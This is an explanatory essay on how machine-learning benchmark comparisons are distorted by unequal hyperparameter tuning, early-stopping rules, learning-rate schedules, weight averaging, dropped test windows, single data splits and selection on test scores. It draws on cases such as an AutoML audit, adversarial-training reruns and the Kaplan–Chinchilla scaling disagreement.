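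To check whether their own search ranges were too narrow, they looked at trials with at least one hyperparameter within 5% of the edge of its range. If the best settings lay outside the ranges, such trials should be more common among the best 10% than among all trials. For the median algorithm, the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. It was largest for CQL, at 4.8 points, so a wider search might have slightly improved CQL's results, which were near the bottom on the continuous tasks.

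A researcher who can't run 25 trials can still start from better defaults. Omi and colleagues set each hyperparameter to its median value in the best 10% of trials, then tested these values with six algorithms in 25 environments that were not used to choose them. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the policy that generated the data, the average of the middle half of scores was 0.47 with the software library's defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults and 0.93 with full tuning. A new method with full tuning could therefore score about twice as high as a baseline on library defaults, even if the two were equally good.

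### Equal trials, equal time or equal compute

The comparison so far counts trials equally, but a trial can take much longer for one model than for another. In the sentiment task of Dodge and colleagues, a trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the convolutional network, so logistic regression can finish 50 trials in the time the network needs for 2. The network performs better after about 10 trials each, but with equal time it would have to beat the result of logistic regression's completed search.

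Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of representing words for a text classifier under different time budgets. Simple word vectors were best for budgets under 2 hours. Between about 6 hours and a day, adding features from ELMo, a pretrained language model, was best if ELMo itself was left unchanged. With 10 days, training ELMo's weights as well was best. An earlier paper had recommended leaving the weights unchanged, which is wrong for a 10-day budget.

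Equal time doesn't give each model an equally thorough search, though. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 tabular biomedical datasets, such as health records and gene measurements. It tuned all but two of the models, trying up to 100 configurations of each within 6 hours per search (or 2 hours per fold with cross-validation). The paper states that this gives models equal time but not equally exhaustive searches. In 6 hours, a search can cover all 100 configurations of a model that trains in 3 minutes, but only 6 of one that takes an hour. If the slower model then loses, it may be worse, or it may have needed more trials.

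Whether a time limit on tuning is unfair to slow models depends on the claim. A hospital that has only 6 hours for tuning needs to know which model does best in 6 hours, so slowness is a real disadvantage. A researcher who wants to know whether an architecture can represent something that others can't should let the slow model finish its search. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues list how many configurations each search completed, so readers can see where the time limit was severe. Their survey of other benchmarks for tabular data shows that "tuned" can refer to very different search budgets. TabZilla allows 30 configurations and 10 hours per search, TabArena allows 200 configurations and an hour for each configuration, and AMLB sets no limit on the number of configurations but stops the search after 1 or 4 hours.

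Time is also a poor measure when the hardware differs. Dodge and colleagues timed logistic regression on a laptop-class processor and the convolutional network on a graphics card. Counting compute, in processor-hours or arithmetic operations, would correct for some of this difference. But counting compute favours models whose operations run slowly on existing hardware, because it ignores the extra waiting time. Neither time nor compute includes the human work of writing the code and choosing the hyperparameter ranges.

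Giving each model the same number of trials has a different weakness, because that number covers a small search space much more thoroughly than a large one. For example, Omi and colleagues tuned 6 hyperparameters for the algorithm ACT and 12 for VQ-BeT, and aimed for 200 trials of each. Dodge and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple way to make such comparisons fair, and they recommend reporting the whole search. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) similarly shows each optimizer's performance at several search budgets, so that readers can see how easy it is to tune and how well it can perform.

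### A 60-second budget that took 120 seconds

Whatever unit researchers use for a tuning budget, they still have to enforce it. In August 2026, Zhang and Zhao published *Winning by Peeking*, an audit of their own AutoML system, Orcetra. An AutoML system chooses a type of model and its hyperparameters automatically. Orcetra runs a mostly random search over standard models, and its developers don't describe any part of it as clever. Yet with a budget of 60 seconds per dataset, it appeared to beat two established systems, FLAML and AutoGluon. It had the best score on 57.1% of 513 datasets, against 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML.

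Orcetra checked its 60-second limit only before training each new candidate and never interrupted training, so a slow model that started at second 59 could run for minutes. The median time was 120 seconds for Orcetra, 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Orcetra also chose its final model by test score, while the other two used only training data to choose theirs.

Zhang and Zhao reran the comparison on 143 of the datasets. They made Orcetra choose by validation score, put its search under an outside process that could stop it, and gave every system the same number of processor cores. The share of datasets won by each system changed as follows:

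| | Original comparison | Corrected comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orcetra | 59.4% | 34.3% |
| AutoGluon | 19.6% | 27.3% |
| FLAML | 11.2% | 28.0% |
| Tie | 9.8% | 10.5% |

Orcetra still had the most wins, but its lead over each rival was small enough to be due to chance (73 wins to 62 against FLAML, and 68 to 62 against AutoGluon).

Zhang and Zhao separated the effect of the selection rule from that of unequal compute by scoring the same searches on 104 datasets in two ways. Orcetra won on 37.5% of the datasets with selection by test score and 32.7% with selection by validation score. They therefore attribute 4.8 points of the 25.1-point fall in its win rate to the selection rule, and most of the remaining 20.3 points to unequal compute.

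The 4.8 points come from a controlled measurement, but the share attributed to compute is mainly the remainder. That remainder also includes any effect of having less data for the search, and it combines results from 104 datasets with results from 143. Some other evidence supports a large role for compute. In the original run, Orcetra won 44.4% of the 63 datasets where it took no longer than either rival, though these were probably easier datasets. But an earlier test with a 30-second budget is hard to reconcile with the split. Orcetra and FLAML used almost the same median time, 30.0 and 31.3 seconds, yet Orcetra won 78.4% of datasets and FLAML won 14.6%. Either choosing by test score helped Orcetra much more in that test, or Orcetra is better than FLAML when time is very short. Rerunning the 30-second test with validation-based selection would help settle this.

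The audit also shows that systems given the same time limit can use different amounts of compute. The original 60-second run processed four datasets at once on a 20-core machine, and every model tried to use all the cores. FLAML and AutoGluon kept closer to the limit by completing fewer trials, while Orcetra completed its trials and took longer. When Zhang and Zhao later repeated the 131 regression tasks to test a new feature, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91. The feature had no effect, and Orcetra's scores were identical on 117 of the tasks. The other systems did worse because the machine was busier. Recording the actual running time and the number of completed trials takes little effort and would have exposed the problem.

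### A tuned linear regression

Forecasting benchmarks for pretrained models usually include a few simple baselines, such as repeating the last seasonal cycle or running DLinear. In 2025, *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reported that a carefully tuned linear regression does much better than these baselines suggest. On benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval, a large collection of forecasting tasks, the regression beat many deep models, including iTransformer, as well as the pretrained forecaster Chronos Base, since succeeded by Chronos-2.

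Toner and Darlow showed that several popular linear forecasters are equivalent to ordinary regression. The tuned regression's lead over the usual linear baselines must therefore come mostly from how people fit and tune the models. If a new model beats only an untuned DLinear, its developers can't tell how much of the gain would remain against a better-tuned linear model.

Dodge and colleagues give a rule for comparisons with unequal tuning budgets. If the model with the smaller budget wins, tuning it more can't overturn the result, but if the model with the larger budget wins, the budget may be the reason. Here the linear regression was carefully tuned and iTransformer used standard settings, so iTransformer might win after an equally careful search, and the result doesn't show that linear regression is better in general. A new deep model that loses to the regression has a more immediate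 problem, because its developers could easily have run this baseline themselves.

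## How can the decision when to stop training create a false gain?

Two models can receive the same number of tuning trials but train for different lengths of time in each trial. A network usually fits its training data better the longer it trains, but its error on new data may fall for a while and then rise or fluctuate. The reported score therefore depends on which point in the training run the researchers choose. If they choose that point differently for two models, one can appear better for that reason alone.

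### How early stopping works

Training proceeds in epochs, each of which is one pass through the training data. Researchers who use early stopping first set a maximum number of epochs and a patience. The program then follows these steps:

1. Train for one epoch.
2. Compute the loss on the validation set.
3. If this is the lowest validation loss so far, save a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) and set a counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
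4. Stop if the counter has reached the patience or the run has reached the maximum number of epochs. Otherwise, go back to step 1.
5. Restore the saved checkpoint and compute its test score.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, give a formal version. Let ℓ_t be the validation loss after epoch t, T the patience and E the maximum number of epochs. Training stops at the first epoch t for which t = E, or for which t > T and

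ℓ_(t−T) ≤ min(ℓ_(t−T+1), …, ℓ_t)

An equal score does not count as an improvement.

Suppose model A's best validation loss is 0.44, which it reaches by improving steadily. Model B's losses are less regular:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss of B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Epochs without improvement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

With a patience of 3, B stops after epoch 5. The program restores the checkpoint from epoch 2, and B loses to A, 0.55 to 0.44 (lower is better). With a patience of 5, training continues to epoch 6, and B wins, 0.43 to 0.44. A and B have the same patience in both comparisons, but a shared rule can still favour the model whose loss falls more smoothly.

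Published forecasting protocols differ by much more than 3 versus 5. Brigato and colleagues trained for at most 15 epochs with a patience of 3. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) allowed 80 epochs with a patience of 15. Berthelier and colleagues trained every variant for 1,200 epochs. All three studies included some version of PatchTST.

However, epochs are a poor unit for comparing these protocols. Brigato and colleagues used batches of 8 examples in their search, and Berthelier and colleagues used batches of 256. On a dataset with 8,000 training windows, an epoch would contain 1,000 weight updates with batches of 8 and about 31 with batches of 256. Berthelier and colleagues' 1,200 epochs are 80 times Brigato and colleagues' 15, but they would contain only about 2.5 times as many updates. A patience of 3 epochs would cover 3,000 updates with the small batches and fewer than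 100 with the large ones.

The effect of a stopping rule also depends on how the learning rate is lowered. Yıldırım's program halves the rate when the validation loss has stalled for about three epochs, so a patience of 15 lets the model train at several lower rates before the run ends. A patience of 3 would end the run before the first reduction. Brigato and colleagues lowered the rate exponentially regardless of progress. If such a schedule halved the rate every epoch, epoch 15 would run at 1/16,384 of the initial rate, and raising the maximum number of epochs would change very little.

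### Stopping one method early and not the other

In 2020, a retest of image classifiers showed that early stopping could account for several years of apparent progress. The classifiers were meant to withstand adversarial attacks, which change each pixel slightly to cause a wrong answer. Adversarial training means training the network on attacked images. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image by a small step that raises the network's loss, then trims the total change to stay within a limit. Robust error is the share of attacked test images that the network gets wrong.

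In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network this way on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Its robust error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Researchers had little reason to expect this, because ordinary image classifiers rarely get so much worse with longer training.

TRADES, a newer method, had a published robust error of 43.4%, which people regarded as a substantial improvement on plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues reran it and found the same rise:

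| | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES, rerun | 44.1% | 50.6% |

If we compare the published TRADES result with plain training at its end, the gain of 8.0 percentage points splits as follows:

51.4 − 43.4 = (51.4 − 43.2) + (43.2 − 43.4) = 8.2 − 0.2

Early stopping accounts for the whole gain. The attacks behind these figures differed slightly in strength, but plain training with early stopping still did better when tested with the same network and the attack from the TRADES paper. Its robust error was 42.3%, about one percentage point below the published TRADES result. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all recent algorithmic gains over plain PGD training.

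They found the same rise in error on other datasets, including CIFAR-100 (from 71.9% to 78.6%) and ImageNet (from 62.7% to 85.5%). They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting on a smaller network. Only training on 500,000 additional images with machine-generated labels did clearly better than early stopping, lowering the best robust error from about 46.7% to 40.2%. The 40.2% figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because the error still varied by about 4 points between the last few epochs, around an average of 47.1%, and the best checkpoint was partly due to luck.

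Later that year, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that stopping was only one of several confounds in this field, because published defences also differed in weight decay, training schedules and other basic settings. A slight change in weight decay alone could reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%, roughly the size of the early-stopping effect. When they reimplemented earlier defences with the same improved training settings, they obtained the best results to date. The newer defences may therefore have had merit, but the original comparisons could not show how much.

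### Which score chooses the checkpoint?

Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoints in the table above by test score, as the TRADES result had also required. This breaks the rule against using test data to choose a model, and it favours models whose scores fluctuate more. Suppose two models both have an average test error of 0.400, but the standard deviation between checkpoints is 0.002 for one and 0.010 for the other. With ten independent checkpoints each, the lowest test error will average about 0.397 for the first and 0.385 for the second, making the less stable model appear better by 0.012.

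Rice and colleagues checked whether this problem explained their result. They chose the checkpoint using a validation set of 1,000 held-out training images. The robust error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they chose by test score. Most of the benefit of early stopping therefore remains when the test set is not used to choose the checkpoint.

Researchers who use only validation data still have to decide which validation score to monitor. Apicella and colleagues compared several of these scores on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. They trained each network to the end and recorded its scores after every epoch. For each monitored score, they chose a checkpoint from the whole run and separately worked out where early stopping with a patience of 20 would have ended the run. They then measured the gap, the percentage by which the chosen checkpoint's test score fell short of the best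 test score in the full run.

The table shows the gap for tabular networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The target metric was macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight. In 95% of runs, the gap was no larger than the figure shown.

| Validation score used | Choose from the full run | Also use it to stop training |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% |
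| C-Loss, an alternative loss | 21.8% | 38.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |

The ranking of these scores reverses when they are used to decide when to stop training. Macro-F1, the best for choosing a checkpoint from a finished run, becomes the worst. One likely reason is that macro-F1 changes only when the network assigns an example to a different class. It can stay level for 20 epochs while the network is still giving the correct classes higher probabilities, and those epochs count toward the patience limit.

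The networks on tabular data could train for 20,000 epochs, so a patience of 20 was only 0.1% of the maximum. A longer patience would probably have narrowed the difference between the two columns. The results still show how a shared stopping rule can distort a comparison between training methods. On the image datasets, stopping on validation cross-entropy gave a 95th-percentile accuracy gap of 18.3% for networks trained with cross-entropy and 90.4% for networks trained with C-Loss. Choosing from the full run reduced the C-Loss gap to 43.2% and left the cross-entropy gap unchanged. Anyone who applied the shared rule would conclude that C-Loss was a very poor training method, even though much of its gap came from stopping too soon.

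### Cutting off weak trials during a search

Many hyperparameter searches also stop a trial as soon as its configuration seems unlikely to be the best. The survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) calls this early discarding and distinguishes it from early stopping, which ends training once a model's progress has levelled off.

A common method is successive halving, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. The program trains all configurations for a few epochs, drops the worst, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until at least one has reached the maximum number of epochs. If it drops half each time, 8 configurations become 4, then 2, then 1.

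Stopping weak trials early favours configurations that start fast. Suppose one configuration of a model has validation losses of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.47 after 3, 6 and 12 epochs, and another, with a lower learning rate, has losses of 0.58, 0.49 and 0.43. A tuning program that keeps only the better one after 3 epochs will report 0.47 as the model's best result. If a rival model's best configuration starts fast and reaches 0.45, the rival wins, although both models had the same number of trials and the dropped configuration would have reached 0.43.

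Brigato and colleagues used successive halving in their search of 40 trials per model, with a minimum of 3 epochs and a reduction factor of 2. That would put the checks at 3, 6 and 12 epochs. If the program halved the trials exactly each time, 20 would end after 3 epochs, 10 after 6 and 5 after 12, leaving 5 to reach epoch 15. The search for each model would then take 255 epochs of training instead of 600. This is a sensible way to save computation, and because they searched each model separately, the search never compared slow models with fast ones. But a model whose best settings improve slowly at first would still be at a disadvantage.

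Successive halving works only if the configurations it discards would not later have reached a lower loss than the survivors. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) tested an even harsher rule, judging configurations after a single epoch, and found that it worked surprisingly well. Slow starters therefore cannot have overtaken the leaders often. The tests covered general regression and classification tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasting models.

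### Comparing runs before the learning rate has fallen

The learning rate usually rises during a warmup and then falls gradually, often along a cosine curve, until the end of the run. A high rate makes fast progress but keeps the weights jumping around a good solution, and lowering it lets them settle, so much of the improvement in the loss comes late in the run.

A model halfway through a 100,000-step schedule is therefore not equivalent to one that has finished a 50,000-step schedule. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that at any number of steps, the best language model was always the one whose cosine schedule ended there. Comparing a finished run of one model with an intermediate checkpoint of another would put the second model at a disadvantage because its schedule is unfinished.

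A disagreement about how to train large language models seemed to come from this mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated how the best model size N grows with the available computing power C, using a power law:

N ∝ C^a

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the best model size grows with compute raised to the power of about 0.73. By that estimate, developers with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) put the exponent at about 0.50, which means increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which used the same compute but had 280 billion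 parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model, and had taken the losses of shorter runs from partway through it. Those losses were higher than they would have been with a schedule that matched their length, so training on little text looked worse than it was. At small compute budgets, where short runs are best, this would make the best amount of text seem too large and the best model too small. The best model size would then appear to grow faster with compute than it really does.

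The argument is plausible, but a later reanalysis found that decay had little to do with the disagreement. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained more than 900 models. They began with a close copy of the 2020 set-up and then corrected it. The exponent a changed as follows on two collections of web text:

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
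|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the computation in the output layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also give every run a full decay | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The right comparison for the first row is 0.88, the 2020 estimate before Kaplan and colleagues adjusted it for batch size. Adding decay lowered the exponent by only about 0.03, and the last row reaches the Chinchilla value without decay.

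Decay probably mattered so little because the best runs in the copied set-up never used more than 10 billion tokens of the 131-billion-token schedule, so the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5% in any of them. All the models were almost equally far from finishing the schedule, and this barely affected which size looked best. The warmup did affect them unequally, because it lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, as long as the entire best run for some small models. Porian and colleagues therefore confirmed that comparing runs at unequal points of a schedule had distorted the law, but the inequality arose mainly at the start of training.

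*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also explains most of the gap without appealing to learning-rate decay. It simulated small models using the Chinchilla formula, excluded embedding parameters from the model size as Kaplan and colleagues did, and obtained exponents close to 0.73. But decay still matters for other comparisons, because Porian and colleagues found that it substantially lowered the loss. A model that had completed its decay would therefore have an unfair advantage over one that hadn't.

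Whether learning-rate decay changes a ranking depends on what researchers are comparing. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers changed as the learning rate fell. But *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), which compared warmup lengths for a model with 100 million parameters, found mostly the same ranking before and after decay. The exceptions favoured longer warmups. The experiment used one seed and one optimizer, so it supports using unfinished runs to choose a warmup length but not an optimizer.

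*ZEMA* (2026), which proposes a new optimizer, reports unfinished runs well. It compares the optimizer with AdamW at several points in a 3.2-billion-token schedule, and warns that the loss at 0.4 billion tokens is not what a finished run of that length would achieve. It adds that the comparison at each point is unaffected because both optimizers share the schedule. That is true of the losses measured there, but the ranking might differ if both runs had been designed to end at that point. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends reporting several endpoints, including the planned final number of tokens.

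Researchers can get finished models for several training lengths from one long run by keeping the learning rate constant, copying the model at each length of interest, and lowering the rate to zero as the copy continues training. This takes more compute than using the intermediate losses from one run, but less than doing a full run for every length.

### Weight averaging

Another way to reduce the noise between checkpoints is to average their weights. The usual method is an exponential moving average (EMA). After every update, the program also updates a second set of weights:

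new average = α · old average + (1 − α) · current weights

With α = 0.99, the average covers roughly the weights from the last 100 updates, and with α = 0.999 roughly the last 1,000. Training continues from the current weights, while the model uses the averaged weights to make predictions. If only one of two models uses averaging, this difference confounds the comparison between them.

Lu, Meng and Chen (2026), in *ReNF*, proposed a forecasting model made of simple fully connected layers. They noticed that validation and test losses often moved in different directions during training, so early stopping saved poor checkpoints. They therefore used averaged weights for both early stopping and testing, and tuned α for their own model. They ran the rival models from the official code, apparently without averaging. They also published their own results without averaging, which makes it possible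 to check how much of the lead depends on it. These are MSEs averaged over the four usual horizons:

| Dataset | ReNF | ReNF without averaging | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.391 | 0.409 | 0.401 |
| ETTh2 | 0.327 | 0.355 | 0.336 |
| ETTm1 | 0.331 | 0.358 | 0.338 |
| ETTm2 | 0.243 | 0.252 | 0.247 |
| Weather | 0.214 | 0.216 | 0.219 |
| Electricity | 0.145 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Traffic | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.357 |
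| Solar | 0.176 | 0.191 | 0.183 |

With averaging, ReNF beats every rival on seven of the eight datasets. Without it, ReNF leads only on Weather and ties on Electricity. On ETTh1, its lead over the best rival splits into

0.401 − 0.391 = (0.401 − 0.409) + (0.409 − 0.391) = −0.008 + 0.018

On the four datasets where Lu and colleagues removed two of the architecture's new features one at a time, removing the averaging also raised the error more than removing either feature.

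This doesn't prove that ReNF has a worse architecture than its rivals. Lu and colleagues tuned it with averaging, so it might do better without averaging if they retuned it. The rivals might also gain less from averaging than ReNF does. Lu and colleagues present averaging as one of their contributions, and their results are good evidence that forecasters should use it. But averaging isn't specific to ReNF, so to find out which architecture is best, someone would have to run the two strongest rivals, TimeBridge and DUET, with averaging too.

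Averaging weights can provide much of the benefit of learning-rate decay. *Training for the Model You Return* (2026) tested PACE, a method that returns averaged weights, on a 124-million-parameter language model. PACE kept the learning rate constant. Copies of an ordinary AdamW run, with the learning rate decayed at 50%, 75% and 100% of the training budget, only matched PACE's loss at those points. PACE would therefore look much better against an AdamW run before decay than against a finished one.

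### A shared rule, a shared limit and full curves

The simplest safeguard is to fix one stopping rule before training and apply it to every model. Researchers who have seen the loss curves of A and B could choose a patience of 3 or 5 to favor the model they preferred. Setting the rule in advance prevents that, although the rule can still suit one model better than the other. It should specify which validation score to use and whether the program averages the weights. If the batch sizes differ, it should also give the patience in weight updates as well as epochs.

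Training every model up to a shared limit and then choosing the checkpoint with the best validation score removes the patience setting from the comparison. The full run includes every checkpoint that early stopping would have considered, so its best validation score can't be worse than the one early stopping would have found. The test score can still be worse if the validation set is small or unrepresentative. This approach also takes more compute, because models keep training after they stop improving.

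The limit can be a number of epochs, a number of updates or an amount of compute. A compute limit is the most useful for someone with a fixed budget, because any compute left when a model stops early can be used to try another configuration. Each learning-rate schedule should end at the limit, because otherwise the comparison includes unfinished runs.

Researchers can make the choice of rule less important by publishing the validation loss after every epoch up to the limit. Apicella and colleagues showed that anyone can use such a record to work out where a given patience would have stopped the run. A reader needed only six numbers to see that model B loses with a patience of 3 and wins with a patience of 5. The record also shows whether a model was still improving when it reached the limit, in which case a longer run might change the result.

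## What goes wrong when everyone uses the same test set?

Even after researchers choose a checkpoint, its score depends on which examples are in the test set. In most fields everyone uses the same public test set, which makes small differences between models easier to measure. But a whole field's rankings can then depend on the quirks of one set of examples, and people who look at enough test scores can end up choosing models that merely suit those examples.

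### Why shared examples make comparisons more precise

Suppose two invented classifiers take the same test of 1,000 examples:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 780 | 20 |
| A wrong | 40 | 160 |

On a test set of 1,000 examples, A has an accuracy of 80% and B has an accuracy of 82%. Another random sample of 1,000 examples would give slightly different figures. The standard error is the typical size of this sampling error. For an accuracy p on n examples, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points here. If A and B were tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference between them would be 1.75 points, almost as large as B's lead of 2 points.

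On a shared test, the 940 examples that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out. If d is the share of examples that only one model gets right, and δ is the difference in accuracy, the standard error of the difference is

√((d − δ²)/n) = √((0.060 − 0.0004)/1,000) = 0.77 points

B's lead is now 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.1, with no extra data.

Real models also share many of their mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 classifiers on the ImageNet photographs in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. The overlap therefore reduces d, the share of images on which only one of the two is right, from 38% to 15%, which makes a comparison as precise as using 2.5 times as many images.

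The same applies to forecasting, where an unusual few weeks raise every model's error. The benefit disappears if two papers count different weeks.

### The missing last batch

Forecasting programs process test windows in batches, and some discard the last batch if it is incomplete. *XCTFormer* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model, explains that they do this because older code often gave each batch's error equal weight in the average, regardless of the batch's size. If two batches of 32 windows have an error of 0.4 and a final batch of one window has an error of 1.0, the equal-weight average is 0.6, although the true average over the 65 windows is 0.41. Discarding the small batch avoids this distortion but loses data, so it is better to keep every batch and weight it by its size.

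The loss can be large. The test period of ETTh2 has 2,880 hourly steps, which gives 2,880 − 336 + 1 = 2,545 test windows at a horizon of 336. A batch size of 512 fills four batches and drops the remaining 497 windows, almost a fifth of the test set. Qiu and colleagues measured the MSE of three older models at different batch sizes with this setting turned on:

| Batch size | Windows dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
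|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

PatchTST scores worse than FEDformer at a batch size of 32 but better at 64. Someone who tested PatchTST at 512 and compared the result with a PatchTST score at 32 copied from another paper would see an apparent 16% improvement in the same model.

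We can also calculate the error on the dropped windows from the table, assuming that each column comes from one trained model. For PatchTST, the errors on all 2,545 windows add up to 2,545 × 0.4203 ≈ 1,070, and those on the first 2,432 add up to 2,432 × 0.3750 = 912. The last 113 windows therefore have an average error of about 1.40, more than three times the overall average. FEDformer's average error on them is 0.84. PatchTST is better on the first 2,432 windows, but FEDformer is so much better on the last 113 that it has the lower error overall. Which model ranks higher on ETTh2 therefore depends on whether the test set includes 113 windows that all start within five days of one another.

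The problem mainly affects small datasets. *SparseTSF* (2024), which introduced a forecasting model with about a thousand parameters, reports that large batches substantially improved scores on ETTh1 and ETTh2 but made little difference on other datasets. In the paper's corrected results, the model still compared well with the others.

Ait Yahia and colleagues traced the setting to the Informer code, which many later projects copied. In September 2026 they checked 16 forecasting repositories and found that six still dropped test windows by default: RLinear, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch. RLinear's developers last updated its code before anyone reported the bug. A seventh repository, S-Mamba, also has the setting turned on, but it tests one window at a time and so drops none.

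The xPatch developers deliberately keep the setting to match published baselines, and they direct readers to separate results without it. This is a reasonable way to compare a model with older published results, but the test sets are the same only if the batch sizes also match.

Matching the windows themselves is safer. *Training on the Future* (2026), an audit of forecasters that keep learning during the test, used two code bases that produced 12,171 and 12,170 windows from ETTh2. It labelled each window by its position in the series and scored every method only on the windows that both code bases produced. One window in 12,000 would hardly change the scores, but the same check would have caught the 497 missing ones.

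### One split of the data

Even if every paper tests models on the same examples, the ranking may depend on how someone originally divided the data. The best-known demonstration concerns graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using information from neighbouring nodes. A typical task is to identify the topic of a scientific paper from its words and citations. For years, researchers tested new models on three citation datasets, always with the same division into training, validation and test nodes, called the Planetoid split.

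Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, ran several models on this split and on another random split of the same size. They also averaged each model over 100 random splits, with 20 sets of initial weights for each. These are the accuracies in percent for three of the models:

| Dataset | Model | Planetoid split | Another split | Average of 100 splits |
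|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| | GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 81.8 |
| | MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 81.3 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 69.5 | 68.6 | 71.9 |
| | GAT | 71.0 | 67.7 | 71.4 |
| | MoNet | 70.0 | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| PubMed | GCN | 79.0 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| | GAT | 77.0 | 69.5 | 78.7 |
| | MoNet | 77.7 | 70.7 | 78.6 |

The two splits have different winners on all three datasets, and each split's winner matches the model with the best 100-split average on only one. Rerunning a model with new initial weights would not have revealed this, because scores on a single split varied by only about a point between runs. Across all eight datasets that Shchur and colleagues tested, the plain GCN had the best average rank, although the other models were newer and more complicated.

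These models are now old, but the problem remains. In *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026) tested seven architectures on 15 datasets, using three methods to split the data. The first split the data at random, the second kept class proportions equal across the splits, and the third also balanced how often a node's neighbours belong to its own class. The best architecture differed between these splitting methods on 8 of the 15 datasets.

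They attribute part of the variation in accuracy to the nodes' neighbours. Many graph networks in effect average over a node's neighbours, so a test set can be easier if more of its nodes have neighbours of the same class. Where they found a significant relationship, this accounted for between 2% and 29% of the variation. Their balanced splits gave the most consistent scores on 13 datasets. But we can't credit all eight changes of winner to the splitting method, because each method used only four test sets per dataset, and two of the datasets have just 183 nodes, so one test node is worth about 2 points of accuracy.

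Some differences do persist when the split changes. In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026), differences near zero changed sign between splits on two datasets, but on another dataset a Transformer led by 0.28 to 0.67 points on all ten splits. A small lead can therefore be reliable, but one split isn't enough to establish that.

Mistakes in a shared dataset also affect everyone who uses it. According to Jami and colleagues, two graph datasets, Chameleon and Squirrel, contained duplicate nodes, so some test nodes also appeared in the training data. Researchers corrected the datasets in 2023, after many papers had used them.

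Forecasters can't shuffle their data in the same way, because they split it by date. Their usual test sets are also smaller than they look. The ETTh2 test set has 2,545 overlapping windows, but the period they cover has room for only eight separate 336-hour forecasts. Testing on several different periods would show whether a ranking depends on one bad week.

### Choosing the best of many test scores

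Both problems so far can arise even if nobody looks at the test scores before choosing a model. If researchers choose by test score, they also introduce selection bias, because the best of several scores probably benefited from luck.

Suppose K configurations have the same true accuracy, and each test score has a normally distributed error ε with a standard deviation of σ. For any t > 0,

e^(t·E[max ε]) ≤ E[e^(t·max ε)] ≤ K · e^(t²σ²/2)

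The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of K positive numbers is no bigger than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max ε] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln K)/σ, which gives the bound

E[max ε] ≤ σ√(2 ln K)

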